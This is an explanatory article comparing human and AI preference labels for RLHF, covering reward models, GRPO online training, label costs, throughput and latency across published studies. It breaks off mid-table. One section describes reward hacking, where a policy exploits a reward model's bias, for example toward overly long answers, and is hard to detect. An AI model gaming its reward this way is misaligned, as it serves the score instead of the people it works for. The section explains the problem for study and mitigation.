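# Human and AI preference labels compared: cost, volume, agreement and delay, and what they mean for online reinforcement learning

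## Preference labels, reward models and online reinforcement learning

A preference label is a recorded judgement that one of two answers to the same prompt is better than the other. Developers of large language models use these labels late in training to improve the model's replies. By that stage the model has learned to predict the next word across a huge body of text, and training on example answers has usually taught it to reply to questions. Nobody can write a formula for a helpful or tactful answer that a computer could maximise, but most people can tell which of two answers they prefer, and choosing takes far less effort than writing a good answer.

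Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is training based on people's choices. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, something scores them, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely. When another AI model makes the choices, the method is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a book-length introduction to the field, traces the term RLAIF to Constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic. In that method, a language model reads a prompt, a written principle and two answers marked A and B, and picks the better answer according to the principle. The rest of the training can then run exactly as it would on human labels.

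### From a choice to a score

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey written for statisticians, gives a real example of a preference label from PRISM, a dataset of conversations that 1,500 people in 75 countries held with 21 language models. The prompt was "Do you know who the South African president is?" An older model, Flan-T5-XXL, answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update and advised checking a recent source, since political positions change. The person preferred GPT-4's answer. The label consists only of the prompt, the two answers and the person's choice.

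The label doesn't record the reason for the choice. The person may have cared about the correct name, liked the caution, or preferred a full sentence to two words. The label also doesn't show that the winner is right. Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of the same book, that both answers may be correct, or both wrong, and a model can still learn from the comparison. On some collection forms, people also rate how much better the winner is, on a scale of five or eight points (an even number rules out a tie). Anthropic's early work used eight points, then reduced each rating to a plain choice between the two answers before training.

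To turn choices into scores, developers borrow a model of paired comparisons that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every item a hidden positive strength, and the chance that A beats B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two. Writing each strength as exp(r), where r is a score that may take any value, and dividing through by A's strength gives the usual form:

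P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose GPT-4's answer has a score of 1.5 and the answer "Jacob Zuma" has a score of −0.5. The gap is 2 and exp(−2) is about 0.135, so the probability that GPT-4's answer is preferred is 1/1.135, or about 0.88. Equal scores would give a probability of 0.5. Adding ten to both scores would not change the probability, so a score is meaningful only relative to the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

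The formula treats all raters (the people who give preference labels) as if they shared one hidden scale. But raters differ in expertise, attention and values, as Liu and colleagues note. One common correction multiplies the gap by a reliability factor for each rater. A factor of 0.5 reduces the gap from 2 to 1 and lowers the probability to 0.73. A factor of 0 lowers the probability to 0.5, which means the rater is choosing at random.

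A reward model is a language model modified to output a single number instead of text and then trained on preference labels. For each label, training computes the loss −log P(chosen beats rejected) and adjusts the model to reduce the average loss. In the example, the loss is 0.13. If the person had picked "Jacob Zuma", the loss would have been 2.13, and training would have pushed the score gap about seven times as hard in the opposite direction. A careless label on an easy pair therefore more than cancels the effect of one careful label.

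Once trained, the reward model takes a prompt and a single answer and returns a score, without a rater or a second answer. It can also score answers that no rater has compared.

### One step of online reinforcement learning

The model being trained is called the policy because reinforcement learning treats it as a rule that assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt. Ordinary supervised training uses examples that already exist, whereas in online reinforcement learning the current policy writes new answers throughout training, and those answers become the training data once they are scored. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) describes this process as a loop of generating, evaluating and updating.

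In one run in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), the policy writes five answers to each of 128 prompts, or 640 answers per step. A short program scores each one by comparing the final answer with a known solution, returning 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. In RLHF, the reward model would score the answers instead, and its scores would not be limited to 0 and 1.

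Next, the training code turns scores into advantages, which express how much better or worse an answer did than the other answers to the same prompt. The run uses a common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If two of five answers score 1 and three score 0, the average is 0.4 and the standard deviation is about 0.49, so the two successes each get an advantage of about +1.22 and the three failures about −0.82. If all five score the same, every difference from the average is zero, and the comparison gives the update no direction.

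The update then makes the tokens (words or pieces of words) in the better answers more probable and those in the worse answers less probable. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of such training, explains how clipping keeps the update small. The code records each token's probability when the policy writes it, computes the ratio between that and the token's probability under the current policy, and clips the ratio to a narrow range. Finally, the new weights go back to the machines that generate answers, and the next step begins.

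Any source of judgement must score an answer after the policy finishes writing it and before the code computes advantages. Each answer's advantage depends on an average that includes the scores of other answers in its group, so a single missing score leaves all five advantages undefined. *TAILROLL* (2026) describes synchronous training, in which the update waits for the slowest answer in the batch. A slow judge would delay the update in the same way and leave expensive processors idle.

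A reward model meets the deadline easily. According to *Jet-RL* (2026), it scores a finished answer in a single forward pass, processing the text once and generating none. Some newer reward models write out reasoning about the answer before they score it. *Efficient Resource-Shiftable RL Post-training with Generative Rewards* (2026) treats these models as a heavy load in their own right, because scoring then needs a substantial share of the processors, alongside generation and training.

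Data is strictly on-policy when the policy that generated the answers is the one about to be updated. Lambert observes that real systems seldom meet this standard exactly, because waiting for perfect synchrony slows training, so developers use answers from a slightly older policy. Staleness is the number of updates between the two policies. People who collect preference labels use "on-policy" more loosely, for answers from the current family of models. The PRISM pair would be off-policy for almost any training run, because its two answers came from two unrelated models.

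### Labels collected once and judgements needed every time

Human judgement can enter this process at two different places, and the demands on it differ enormously between them.

In standard RLHF, raters finish labeling before reinforcement learning begins. The usual example is InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose training became the template. According to Lambert, OpenAI used 33,000 prompts to train its reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning that followed. In that second stage, the reward model scored the answers, so the policy could learn from them without waiting for raters, and the run could continue as long as needed without new human labels.

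The alternative is to obtain a new judgement for each new answer. Programmatic checks do this, as do AI judges (language models prompted to compare or score answers) when their scores serve directly as the reward. At the batch size above, a thousand steps would require 640,000 judgements. Existing labels cannot replace them, because the policy generates the answers during training.

How much a label's price and delay matter depends on whether it is used to train a reward model or as a direct reward. A label that costs a dollar and takes a week may be good value for training a reward model, since the expense is spread over every score the model later returns. Used as direct rewards, the same labels would cost $640 a step and stop the run for a week each time. A random error in one direct judgement affects one group in one step, whereas an error that the reward model has learned from its labels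 recurs whenever the policy produces the kind of answer that triggers it.

A third use of labels is offline training, which needs many labels but sets no deadline for them. Direct preference optimization (DPO), for example, trains the policy on stored comparisons without a separate reward model. In its basic form, the policy generates no new answers during training.

### Why a reward model goes out of date

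A fixed set of preference labels compares answers that the policy wrote before reinforcement learning began, but every update changes what the policy writes. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) argue in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a reward model fitted to such labels is therefore usually not the best one for later steps. Fitting selects the parameters with the lowest average loss on pairs from the starting policy, while a later step needs the parameters with the lowest average loss on pairs from the current policy. On the current policy's pairs, the first set of parameters can at best match the second, and typically does so only at the very first step.

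More labels of the old kind do not close the gap. This argument assumes that the reward model cannot represent human preferences perfectly, so it fits the answers it was trained on at the expense of accuracy on others. If it could represent preferences exactly, which nobody expects of a real reward model, one set of parameters would be best for all answers.

Suppose the starting policy writes answers of 50 to 200 words, and raters favour the longer ones because they contain more detail. A reward model that has in effect learned "longer is better" predicts those labels well. Reinforcement learning then pushes the policy to write 1,000-word answers. Raters would find these too long, but no labels cover answers of that length, so the reward model's score keeps rising.

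This drift is more harmful than random drift would be, because the update favours the answers that score highest, and these include answers that the reward model overrates. The result is called overoptimization, or reward hacking. Liu and colleagues stress that high accuracy on held-out pairs from the old policy gives no protection, because the problem arises with answers that were rare or absent in those pairs. For the same reason, it is hard to notice during training. Detecting it would require labelled answers from the regions the policy is currently exploring, according to *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023).

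The usual safeguard is a penalty on the reward that grows as the policy's probabilities move away from the starting model's. It keeps the policy near the answers that the labels cover, but it also limits how far the policy can improve. Asking raters to compare answers from the current policy addresses the cause, but Ackermann and colleagues call that costly and time-consuming and propose reweighting the old labels instead. A pair counts for more if the current policy is more likely to write it than the policy that originally did. If one answer has become three times as probable and the other half as probable, the pair gets a weight of 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. Reweighting adds variance, because a few pairs can carry most of the weight once the two policies have moved far apart.

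Other developers update the reward model during the run. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) reports a general shift in that direction, and the method in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) alternates between updating the reward model on new choices and updating the policy. This makes the raters' speed matter again, since new labels must arrive while the policy still resembles the one whose answers were labelled. It also creates a loop in which the reward model shapes the policy and the policy determines which answers the reward model is trained on next.

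A programmatic check is not fitted to a particular policy's answers, so it does not go out of date as the policy changes, though it misses anything it does not test, such as tone. An AI judge used directly is also not fitted to the starting policy's answers, but it may still misjudge kinds of answer that are unfamiliar to it.

### The sources of judgement and the four quantities

In online reinforcement learning, the reward signal is whatever supplies the score, and the judgement behind it can come from several sources. Raters are crowdworkers, contractors or subject experts paid to compare answers under written instructions. Product users judge answers in passing, by clicking thumbs up or down, choosing between two answers, or asking for another attempt. AI judges do the same work as raters, following a prompt that sometimes includes a rubric, which is a list of criteria for that particular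 question. A reward model's scores reflect the judgements of whoever labelled its training data. Programmatic checks run a test suite or look for a known answer, and can also produce preference labels by pairing a correct solution with an incorrect one.

These sources can be compared on cost, throughput, agreement and latency. Cost is the money spent per label. Throughput is the number of labels a source delivers per unit of time. Agreement is the share of items on which two judges give the same label, and it needs correcting for matches that would occur by chance. Latency is the time between producing an answer and having its label available for training. A source with high throughput can still have high latency. If a vendor delivers 10,000 labels every Friday, for example, an answer that the policy writes on Saturday waits six days for its label.

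## What a label costs

### How to count the cost

A rater's wage is only part of the cost of a human label. The developer also pays the platform that recruits raters, someone to check their work, and the training and tests that raters go through before they start. Some labels fail the checks, so the ones that pass have to cover their cost too. As a formula:

cost per usable label = (wage × time × (1 + fee) + checking) / share kept + set-up / number of usable labels

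Suppose a rater earns $20 an hour and takes one minute per label, which comes to $0.33 in wages. A platform fee of one third of wages raises this to $0.44, and $0.05 for checking raises it to $0.49. If 80% of the labels pass the check, each usable one costs $0.62. Spreading $1,000 of set-up over 10,000 usable labels adds another $0.10. The total is $0.72 per usable label, more than twice the $0.33 in wages.

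Some platforms let buyers reject work without paying for it, but someone still has to review it. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, whether one text was factually consistent with another. They paid $572 for 1,200 approved judgements, or about $0.48 each, and rejected another 1,163, often because the worker had pasted in text instead of explaining the answer. The $572 excludes the considerable time they spent reviewing. If each submission took 30 seconds to review and the reviewer earned $30 an hour, reviewing would add $0.49 to each approved judgement, roughly doubling its cost.

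For an AI judge, the cost depends on the amount of text:

cost per label = calls × (tokens read × input price + tokens written × output price)

OpenAI charges by this formula, with a third, much lower rate for input that its servers have recently processed and cached. A comparison usually takes two calls, with the answers in opposite orders, because a judge may favour whichever answer comes first. Developers who run a judge on their own hardware pay for processor time instead of tokens.

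A programmatic check also takes processor time and the work of writing the tests. The smallest hosted container for running code costs $0.03 per 20 minutes in OpenAI's November 2026 price list, *Flagship models*. A company pays no wages for its users' clicks, but it needs a product in use to collect them.

### The 2023 estimate: $0.06 against $0.67

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) estimated in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* that an AI preference label cost less than a tenth as much as a human one. The task was to read a Reddit post and choose the better of two short summaries.

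For the AI label, they counted an average of 830 input tokens and 61 output tokens of reasoning per call. At the time, GPT-4 cost $0.03 per 1,000 input tokens and $0.06 per 1,000 output tokens. One call therefore cost $0.0249 for input (830 × $0.03/1,000) and $0.0037 for output (61 × $0.06/1,000), or $0.0286 in total. Each label took two calls, one for each order of the summaries, so it cost $0.057, which they rounded to $0.06.

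The estimate for a human label uses the price of Google Cloud's labelling service, which charged between $90 and $129 per 1,000 units of 50 words, or about $0.11 per unit at the midpoint. A post and its two summaries averaged 304 words, or about six units, so one label cost $0.67, with a range of $0.55 to $0.78 across Google's prices.

The ratio is about 12, but both prices are estimates. Lee and colleagues used Google's PaLM 2 as the judge in their experiments but priced it as if it were GPT-4. The human figure is a list price for text classification, charged by length, so it does not reflect how long a person needs to compare two summaries. Lee and colleagues also acknowledge leaving out the training of raters, the higher pay of experts and the work of setting up the AI judge.

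Their formula also counts too few calls. The judge first writes its reasoning, and a second call reads the prompt and the reasoning and returns a probability for each summary. Doing this for both orders of the summaries takes four calls. The second call in each order reads about 891 tokens and costs roughly $0.027, which raises the cost of an AI label to $0.11 and halves the ratio to about 6.

### Prices from actual labelling

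*AlpacaEval*, an automatic test that compares chat models' answers, reports what its labels cost. It used about 650 instructions, each with a pair of answers, and collected four human labels per pair from Mechanical Turk workers paid $21 an hour. It then ran a range of AI judges on the same pairs, mainly to measure how well they matched the human majority, and recorded price and time as well.

| Source of the labels | Price per 1,000 labels | Seconds per 1,000 labels |
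|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | $300 | 36,800 |
| GPT-4 | $13.60 | 1,455 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | $5.50 | 864 |
| ChatGPT | $0.80 | 285 |
| Llama 3 70B | $0.40 | 209 |

The human figure is one person's median working time, about 37 seconds per label, so a team of ten would finish in a tenth of the time. The AI figures are instead elapsed time, which depends on how many requests the provider allowed. With a different prompt, GPT-4 took 17,982 seconds at almost the same price.

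Wages explain only part of the price of a human label. At $21 an hour, the median 36.8 seconds of work costs about $0.21, but each label cost $0.30. The developers don't break down the other $0.09. Platform fees probably make up some of it. The median may also understate the time they paid for, since a few slow workers can pull the average well above it. An average of 51 seconds would explain the full $0.30 without any fee.

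The more recent *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026) compares people and AI models at deciding whether German TikTok comments were hostile to immigrants. This is classification, not preference labelling. The median comment had 13 words, and the rater answered two yes/no questions about it, which takes much less reading than comparing two chatbot answers. Both prices are therefore low, at $0.083 per human label and $0.001 per label from GPT-5.2.

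Having human raters label 5,000 comments cost $416, made up of £234 in wages at £9 an hour and a 33.3% fee to Prolific, which supplied the raters. That excludes an earlier pilot with ten raters, who agreed so poorly on a single broad question that the researchers split it in two. Labelling 25,974 comments with AI cost $28 at OpenAI's half-price rate for jobs that may take up to 24 hours.

The $0.083 is a cost per comment, and some comments had three or six raters. The raters made 8,150 judgements in all, so a single judgement cost about $0.051. Each comment in the human training set had only one rater, so the set cost about $194 at that rate. Hakimi and colleagues calculated $316 using the cost per comment.

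### One comparison at late-2026 prices

The summary comparison that Lee and colleagues priced is a convenient way to compare the cost of current models. The short judgement below uses their token counts, 830 input and 61 output. The long one assumes the judge writes 4,000 tokens of reasoning before giving a label. Both columns include two calls, one for each order of the summaries.

| Judge | Price per million tokens, read / written | Short judgement | Long reasoning |
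|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $0.018 | $0.33 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 / $10 | $0.0045 | $0.083 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $0.0002 | $0.004 |

The prices for Astra and Sol come from OpenAI, the price for Fable from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, and the standard rate for Luna from CostBench's *OpenAI API Usage Pricing* (2026). Different models can split the same text into somewhat different numbers of tokens, so the figures are approximate.

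A short judgement from a flagship model now costs about a third of the 2023 estimate, and one from the cheapest model in the table costs about 1/250 of it. When a flagship model reasons at length, a judgement costs $0.33, which is more than the 2023 estimate and slightly more than the AlpacaEval developers paid for a crowdworker's label. The text the model writes accounts for 96% of that cost.

Hakimi and colleagues measured a similar effect with Qwen3.5, an open-weight model that they ran on their own processors. Labelling all the comments took 2.5 processor-hours without reasoning and 26 hours with it, equivalent to about $7 and $73 at cloud prices. Classifiers trained on the two sets of labels scored almost the same, and neither set was consistently better. Reasoning may help more with comparing two long technical answers than with sorting short comments, so a developer would have to test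 this for each task.

Caching makes long instructions affordable. If every call to Astra includes the same 3,000-token rubric, reading it costs 2.4 cents per call at the full rate and 0.12 cents from the cache.

The price also depends on how soon the developer needs the answer. OpenAI and Anthropic both charge half price for batch jobs. OpenAI also takes 30% off background requests that can wait up to two hours and 40% off those that can wait up to eight, and it charges double for its fast mode. A developer who uses the judge's scores directly in an online run therefore pays at least the standard rate, but can buy labels for training a reward model at the batch price.

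### What an expert label costs

Crowdworkers can judge which of two summaries reads better. For legal arguments or changes to large programs, which they cannot reliably judge, developers hire specialists at much higher pay. AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026), which collects adverts from many platforms, listed a typical range of $35 to $150 an hour and a median of $50 on 5 December 2026. These adverts cover several kinds of AI training work, not only comparing answers. The median for coding was $60 in AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Coding Jobs* (2026).

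Pay varies widely even within a field. In law, medicine and finance, the median advertised rate for roles open to US residents ranged from $24 an hour on one platform to $300 on another, according to AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys $400 an hour.

Suppose an expert needs 30 minutes to read two long answers, check their claims or run their code, and choose one. The wage per label is $25 at the overall median, $30 for a programmer at the coding median and $200 for the attorney. A platform fee like Prolific's would raise the cost of the programmer's label to $40. The companies that supply experts to AI developers set their own margins by contract, so the actual cost may be higher.

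The label at the overall median costs more than 80 times AlpacaEval's $0.30, mostly because the expert spends almost 50 times as long on each label as the crowdworker. The expert's hourly wage is only a little over twice as high. Shortening the task, for example by summarizing where the two answers differ, therefore saves more than hiring cheaper experts would.

### Why the published ratios differ so much

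Estimates put the price of a human label at about 10 to several hundred times that of an AI label. Dividing the human price by the AI price in each of these studies shows why the estimates differ.

| Study and task | Human label | AI label | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues: comparing summaries, GPT-4 prices | $0.67 | $0.057 | 12 |
| *AlpacaEval*: comparing chat answers, GPT-4 | $0.30 | $0.0136 | 22 |
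| Nahum and colleagues: checking factual consistency, GPT-4 | $0.48 | $0.007 | 68 |
| Hakimi and colleagues: classifying comments, GPT-5.2 | $0.083 | $0.0011 | 77 |
| *AlpacaEval*: comparing chat answers, Llama 3 70B | $0.30 | $0.0004 | 750 |

Human prices differ by a factor of 8 and AI prices by a factor of more than 140, so the ratio between them depends mostly on the choice of AI judge. In the AlpacaEval data, with the same raters and the same pairs of answers, a human label costs 22 times as much as a label from GPT-4 and 750 times as much as one from Llama 3 70B.

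The estimated saving also depends on which costs are compared. Nahum and colleagues put it at 100 to 1,000 times. By their figures, one GPT-4 call was about 68 times cheaper than one crowd worker's judgement, and one PaLM 2 call was about 2,000 times cheaper. But they took the majority of three workers' judgements for each final human label, which cost $1.43, and averaged eight calls to the two models for each final AI label, which cost $0.029, making the final AI label about 49 times cheaper. Hakimi and colleagues say AI labelling costs about a tenth as much as human labelling, but they compare $28 for all the AI labels with $316 for a human training set less than a sixth as large. Per label, AI was 77 times cheaper.

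None of these ratios applies to expert work. A programmer's $30 label costs about 90 times as much as a long-reasoning judgement from a flagship model and about 1,650 times as much as a short one. These price differences don't show whether the model's judgement is good enough to replace the programmer's.

### Are AI labels nearly free?

A short AI judgement costs only $0.0002, but labelling a whole training run may still be expensive. The example run of a thousand steps needed 640,000 scores. With one call per answer and the token counts used above, these would cost about $73 from GPT-6 Luna, $5,800 from a flagship model giving short judgements, and $107,000 from the same model with long reasoning. Crowd labels at $0.30 each would cost $192,000.

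The price of a call also excludes the cost of checking the judge against human labels. Hakimi and colleagues tested their classifiers on 1,200 comments that several people had judged. The 4,350 human judgements cost about $220 at the average price, roughly eight times what they paid for all the GPT-5.2 labels. Some of that cost would remain if the classifier were trained on human labels, because it would still need a test set.

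Validation is a fixed cost, so its weight depends on how many labels share it:

full cost per AI label = price per label + validation cost / number of labels

Validating the AI labels for the 25,974 comments raises their cost from $0.0011 to almost $0.01 each. A human label then costs about 9 times as much as an AI label, rather than 77 times. Validation would make up most of the cost up to about 200,000 labels. At a million labels, the full cost would be $0.0013 per label, close to the price without validation.

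Sharing a validated judge spreads the cost in the same way. AlpacaEval checked its judges against 20,000 human labels, which would have cost $6,000 at $0.30 each. One run of the current version costs less than $10, so the same money would pay for more than 600 runs, but everyone who uses the tool benefits from the validation.

In expert fields, validating AI labels can cost far more than producing them. Measuring an agreement rate of around 70% to within three percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 900 pairs. Crowdworkers could label them for $270, but programmers who need half an hour per pair would cost $27,000, even with only one opinion on each. Spread over 100,000 AI labels, that $27,000 adds $0.27 to the cost of each, fifteen times the price of a short judgement from a flagship model.

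The developer can reuse the 900 pairs to test a new judge or prompt without paying the experts again. But once online training has changed the policy, checking the judge on the new answers requires new expert labels, at $30 per pair.

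## How many labels each source delivers, and how many a training run uses

Throughput depends on how many judges work at once and how fast each one works:

throughput = judges working in parallel × labels per hour each

A rater who takes 37 seconds per label, the median in the AlpacaEval data, completes about 780 labels in an eight-hour day, so a hundred such raters deliver 78,000 a day. A hundred experts who need half an hour per label deliver 1,600 a day. If the developer wants three opinions on each pair, the number of pairs labeled per day is a third of these figures.

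### Llama 2's fourteen weekly batches

Developers seldom publish how many human labels they collect in a week. The most detailed public record is Meta's *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), which lists every weekly batch of comparisons that raters made for the Llama 2 chat model.

| Week | Comparisons | Running total | Average tokens per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,561 | 5,561 | 547 |
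| 2 | 17,072 | 22,633 | 555 |
| 3 | 30,146 | 52,779 | 603 |
| 4 | 36,206 | 88,985 | 653 |
| 5 | 49,375 | 138,360 | 604 |
| 6 | 57,746 | 196,106 | 655 |
| 7 | 84,388 | 280,494 | 662 |
| 8 | 95,235 | 375,729 | 670 |
| 9 | 127,235 | 502,964 | 675 |
| 10 | 136,729 | 639,693 | 724 |
| 11 | 136,868 | 776,561 | 812 |
| 12 | 181,293 | 957,854 | 817 |
| 13 | 210,881 | 1,168,735 | 906 |
| 14 | 249,356 | 1,418,091 | 1,008 |

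An example here is the conversation so far plus one of the two answers. The last batch comes to about 36,000 comparisons a day and is 45 times the size of the first. Touvron and colleagues say output grew because more raters joined and existing raters got faster with practice. It grew even though the work became harder. Meta asked for more conversations with several turns, which made the examples longer, and the two answers grew closer in quality as the model improved.

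The first seven weeks produced only a fifth of all the labels, and the last three produced 45%, so a developer who needs 250,000 labels next week can't get them from a workforce that has just started.

The number of raters Meta needed depends on how long each comparison took. At 37 seconds each, the last batch represents 2,550 hours of work, or 64 people working a 40-hour week, if one rater judged each pair. That is probably far too few, because the 37-second figure is for pairs of answers to single instructions, whereas Meta's raters also wrote the prompts and held conversations. A conversation from the last batch, including both answers, is about 1,270 tokens, or 950 words, which takes four minutes to read at 240 words a minute. At five minutes per comparison, the batch represents 20,800 hours, or about 520 full-time raters.

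### How developers buy human labels

Few developers employ hundreds of raters themselves. Most buy labels from vendors that recruit and manage the raters, so the contract limits throughput as much as the raters' speed does.

In Lambert's description, a fairly small contract costs about $500,000 and runs for six weeks. The vendor delivers a batch every week, with larger batches towards the end. In the first weeks, the buyer and the vendor are still adjusting the instructions, and the buyer discards a larger share of each batch. The buyer hopes the labels will improve the model by week four or five.

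The worked example on cost came to $0.72 per usable label. At that price, $500,000 would buy about 690,000 labels, or 16,500 a day over the six weeks. At $40 for a programmer's half-hour comparison, the same money would buy 12,500 labels, or about 300 a day, and would take 26 programmers working full time. Neither price includes the vendor's margin, so the money would actually buy fewer labels.

Paying more doesn't always bring more labels sooner. Buyers have to book raters for mathematics or coding weeks ahead, and often cannot move the booking if they realise that the labels would be more useful a month later. Vendors are short of qualified people and tend to serve large or famous customers first. According to Lambert, some vendors delivered what they had promised only after the customer threatened legal or financial action.

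The buyer also has to supply a model each week to write the answers being compared, and have a training pipeline ready to use the labels when they arrive. Teams without such a pipeline can end up paying for comparisons of answers from a model they no longer trust. In *Lecture 8*, a 2026 talk, Lambert says the industry is far more complex now that it also supplies environments (simulated tasks for training), but still considers a working pipeline essential even for simple preference labels.

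### Recent datasets and public votes

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the largest recent public sets of human labels. NVIDIA started collecting the labels in August 2024 and released them in March 2025. The set contains 40,476 labelled pairs, or about 190 a day over those seven months.

This low rate partly reflects how much work went into each label. Three to five people judged every pair independently, and each wrote a sentence or two explaining the choice. Wang and colleagues kept the three judgements that agreed best and dropped the pair if even those differed widely. The finished labels therefore combine at least 121,000 judgements. More than 6,400 people in 77 countries took part, so each contributed about 19 of the kept judgements on average. Many were specialists, since raters of code needed experience as software engineers and raters of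 science questions needed a relevant degree. The rate of 190 a day doesn't measure what NVIDIA's vendors could have delivered, because the seven months also include filtering and preparing the data, and NVIDIA may not have wanted more labels.

A popular website can gather votes much faster. On LMArena, now called Arena, visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The company counted 50 million votes between May 2025 and its funding announcement in January 2026, or roughly 200,000 a day. The total had reached 82 million by late June 2026, according to *$100M in eight months*, a post by Angelopoulos, the company's chief executive, which suggests a similar rate in the first half of 2026.

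Those votes are less useful to any one developer than the total suggests. They include votes on images and video and are spread over more than 400 models. Each vote involves two models, so an even split would give each model about 250,000 votes in eight months, or around 1,000 a day. It is unclear what the company counts as a vote. Contrary Research, which profiles companies for investors, put the site's total at just over 3.5 million head-to-head votes in September 2025, four months into the eight-month period in which the company counted 50 million.

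### What limits an AI judge

AlpacaEval reports that Llama 3 70B produced 1,000 labels in 209 seconds. At that rate, a single stream of requests running day and night would produce about 413,000 labels a day, nearly 12 times the rate of Llama 2's last batch. Matching that output would take 530 raters working eight-hour days at 37 seconds per label. Asking about every pair twice, with the answers in both orders, would halve the number of labels per day.

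GPT-4's times in AlpacaEval work out to 59,000 labels a day with one prompt and 4,800 with another. These times reflect the provider's limits as well as the judge's speed. A developer can send many requests at once, so throughput grows until it reaches those limits.

Providers usually limit the number of tokens an account may use per minute. If the limit is two million, an account could make 2,245 short judgements a minute, or 3.2 million a day, at 891 tokens each, the length used in the price comparison. If the judge writes 4,000 tokens of reasoning before each judgement, the same limit allows only about 600,000 a day.

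Developers who run the judge themselves are limited by how many processors they have. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two judges in otherwise identical training runs. One was an 8-billion-parameter model that wrote out its judgements. The other was a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, attached to a 1.7-billion-parameter model. By the same point in training, judging had taken 25 hours with the larger model and 2.3 hours with the probe. The policy trained with the probe also scored higher on a set of science questions, at 0.643 compared with 0.594.

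The whole run sped up by much less than a factor of ten, because judging already ran in parallel and the policy still needed time to write its answers and update. The two judges also differ in size, so the gap doesn't show how much time the judge's writing alone adds. Wang and colleagues estimate that, for models of similar size, scoring with a reward model takes about as much computation as generating one token, while a judge that writes hundreds of tokens needs more than 100 times as much.

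### How many scores an online run needs

In online reinforcement learning, every new answer needs a score, so the total is a simple product:

scores = prompts per step × answers per prompt × steps

One run in *HeaPA* (2026) trains a model on mathematics problems for 1,000 steps, with 512 prompts per step and 16 answers to each prompt. It needs 8,192 scores per step, or about 8.2 million in total. Meta's raters, working at the rate of their best week, would need five and a half hours per step and 230 days for the whole run. A single stream of Llama 3 70B judgements would need 20 days for the whole run. The actual run uses a programmatic check, so the scores cost almost nothing.

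Other runs are much smaller. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026), a paper on teaching models to use tools, samples five answers to each of 256 prompts for 500 steps. *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (2026) samples eight answers to each of 128 prompts for 200 steps. Llama 2's reinforcement learning used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older method that needs only one answer per prompt.

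| Run | Prompts × answers per step | Steps | Scores | Days at Llama 2's peak human rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Touvron and colleagues (PPO) | 512 × 1 | 200–400 | 102,000–205,000 | 3–6 |
| *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* | 128 × 8 | 200 | 205,000 | 6 |
| *Knowing When to Ask* | 256 × 5 | 500 | 640,000 | 18 |
| *HeaPA* | 512 × 16 | 1,000 | 8.2 million | 230 |

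The totals differ by a factor of up to 80, so the 230-day figure applies to a large run rather than a typical one. Much of the difference comes from the number of answers per prompt. Larger groups give GRPO a more reliable average to compare each answer with, but every extra answer needs its own score.

Counting only the answers used for training can understate how many scores a run needs. *DAPO* (2025), a widely copied recipe that also uses 512 prompts and 16 answers per prompt, discards groups whose answers all get the same score and samples more prompts until the batch is full. If 40% of groups were discarded, filling a batch would take about 853 prompts and 13,650 scores, instead of 512 prompts and 8,192 scores.

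Extra weight updates need no extra scores if they reuse the same answers. The run in *Knowing When to Ask* goes through each batch four times in small portions, making 80 weight updates per step and 40,000 in total from its 640,000 scores.

Llama 2's row shows that human raters can supply enough labels in total but still be too slow. In its last week of collection, Meta gathered more comparisons than any of its PPO runs needed scores. But each step of the largest model's run took about 330 seconds and used 512 scores. That is 134,000 scores a day, almost four times what the raters delivered at their peak. If raters had supplied the scores, each step would have waited about 20 minutes for them, even with the whole workforce on call day and night.

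### Scoring one answer and comparing two

The 230-day figure also assumes that one human comparison can replace one score. A reward model scores each answer separately, so 16 answers need 16 scores. But raters and many AI judges compare two answers at a time, and the number of comparisons depends on how the developer pairs the answers.

Comparing every pair of n answers takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, or 120 for a group of 16. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA's report on the model of that name, treats this as too many and instead arranges the answers in a circle. The judge compares each answer with the next, and the last with the first, which takes 16 comparisons. Every answer appears once first and once second, which helps offset a judge's preference for one position. An answer's reward is the average of its scores from its two comparisons, so it depends heavily on which answers are next to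 it.

*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes another shortcut, in which the code picks one answer at random as a pivot and the judge compares each of the others with it in both orders. This takes 30 calls for 16 answers. The reward model in *You Only Judge Once* (2026) takes a third approach and scores a whole group of answers in a single pass, though the pass is longer because the model has to read every answer.

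For the run with 8.2 million answers, which form 512,000 groups of 16, the choice makes an enormous difference.

| Way of judging 16 answers | Calls per group | Calls for the whole run |
|---|---|---|
| All answers in one pass | 1 | 512,000 |
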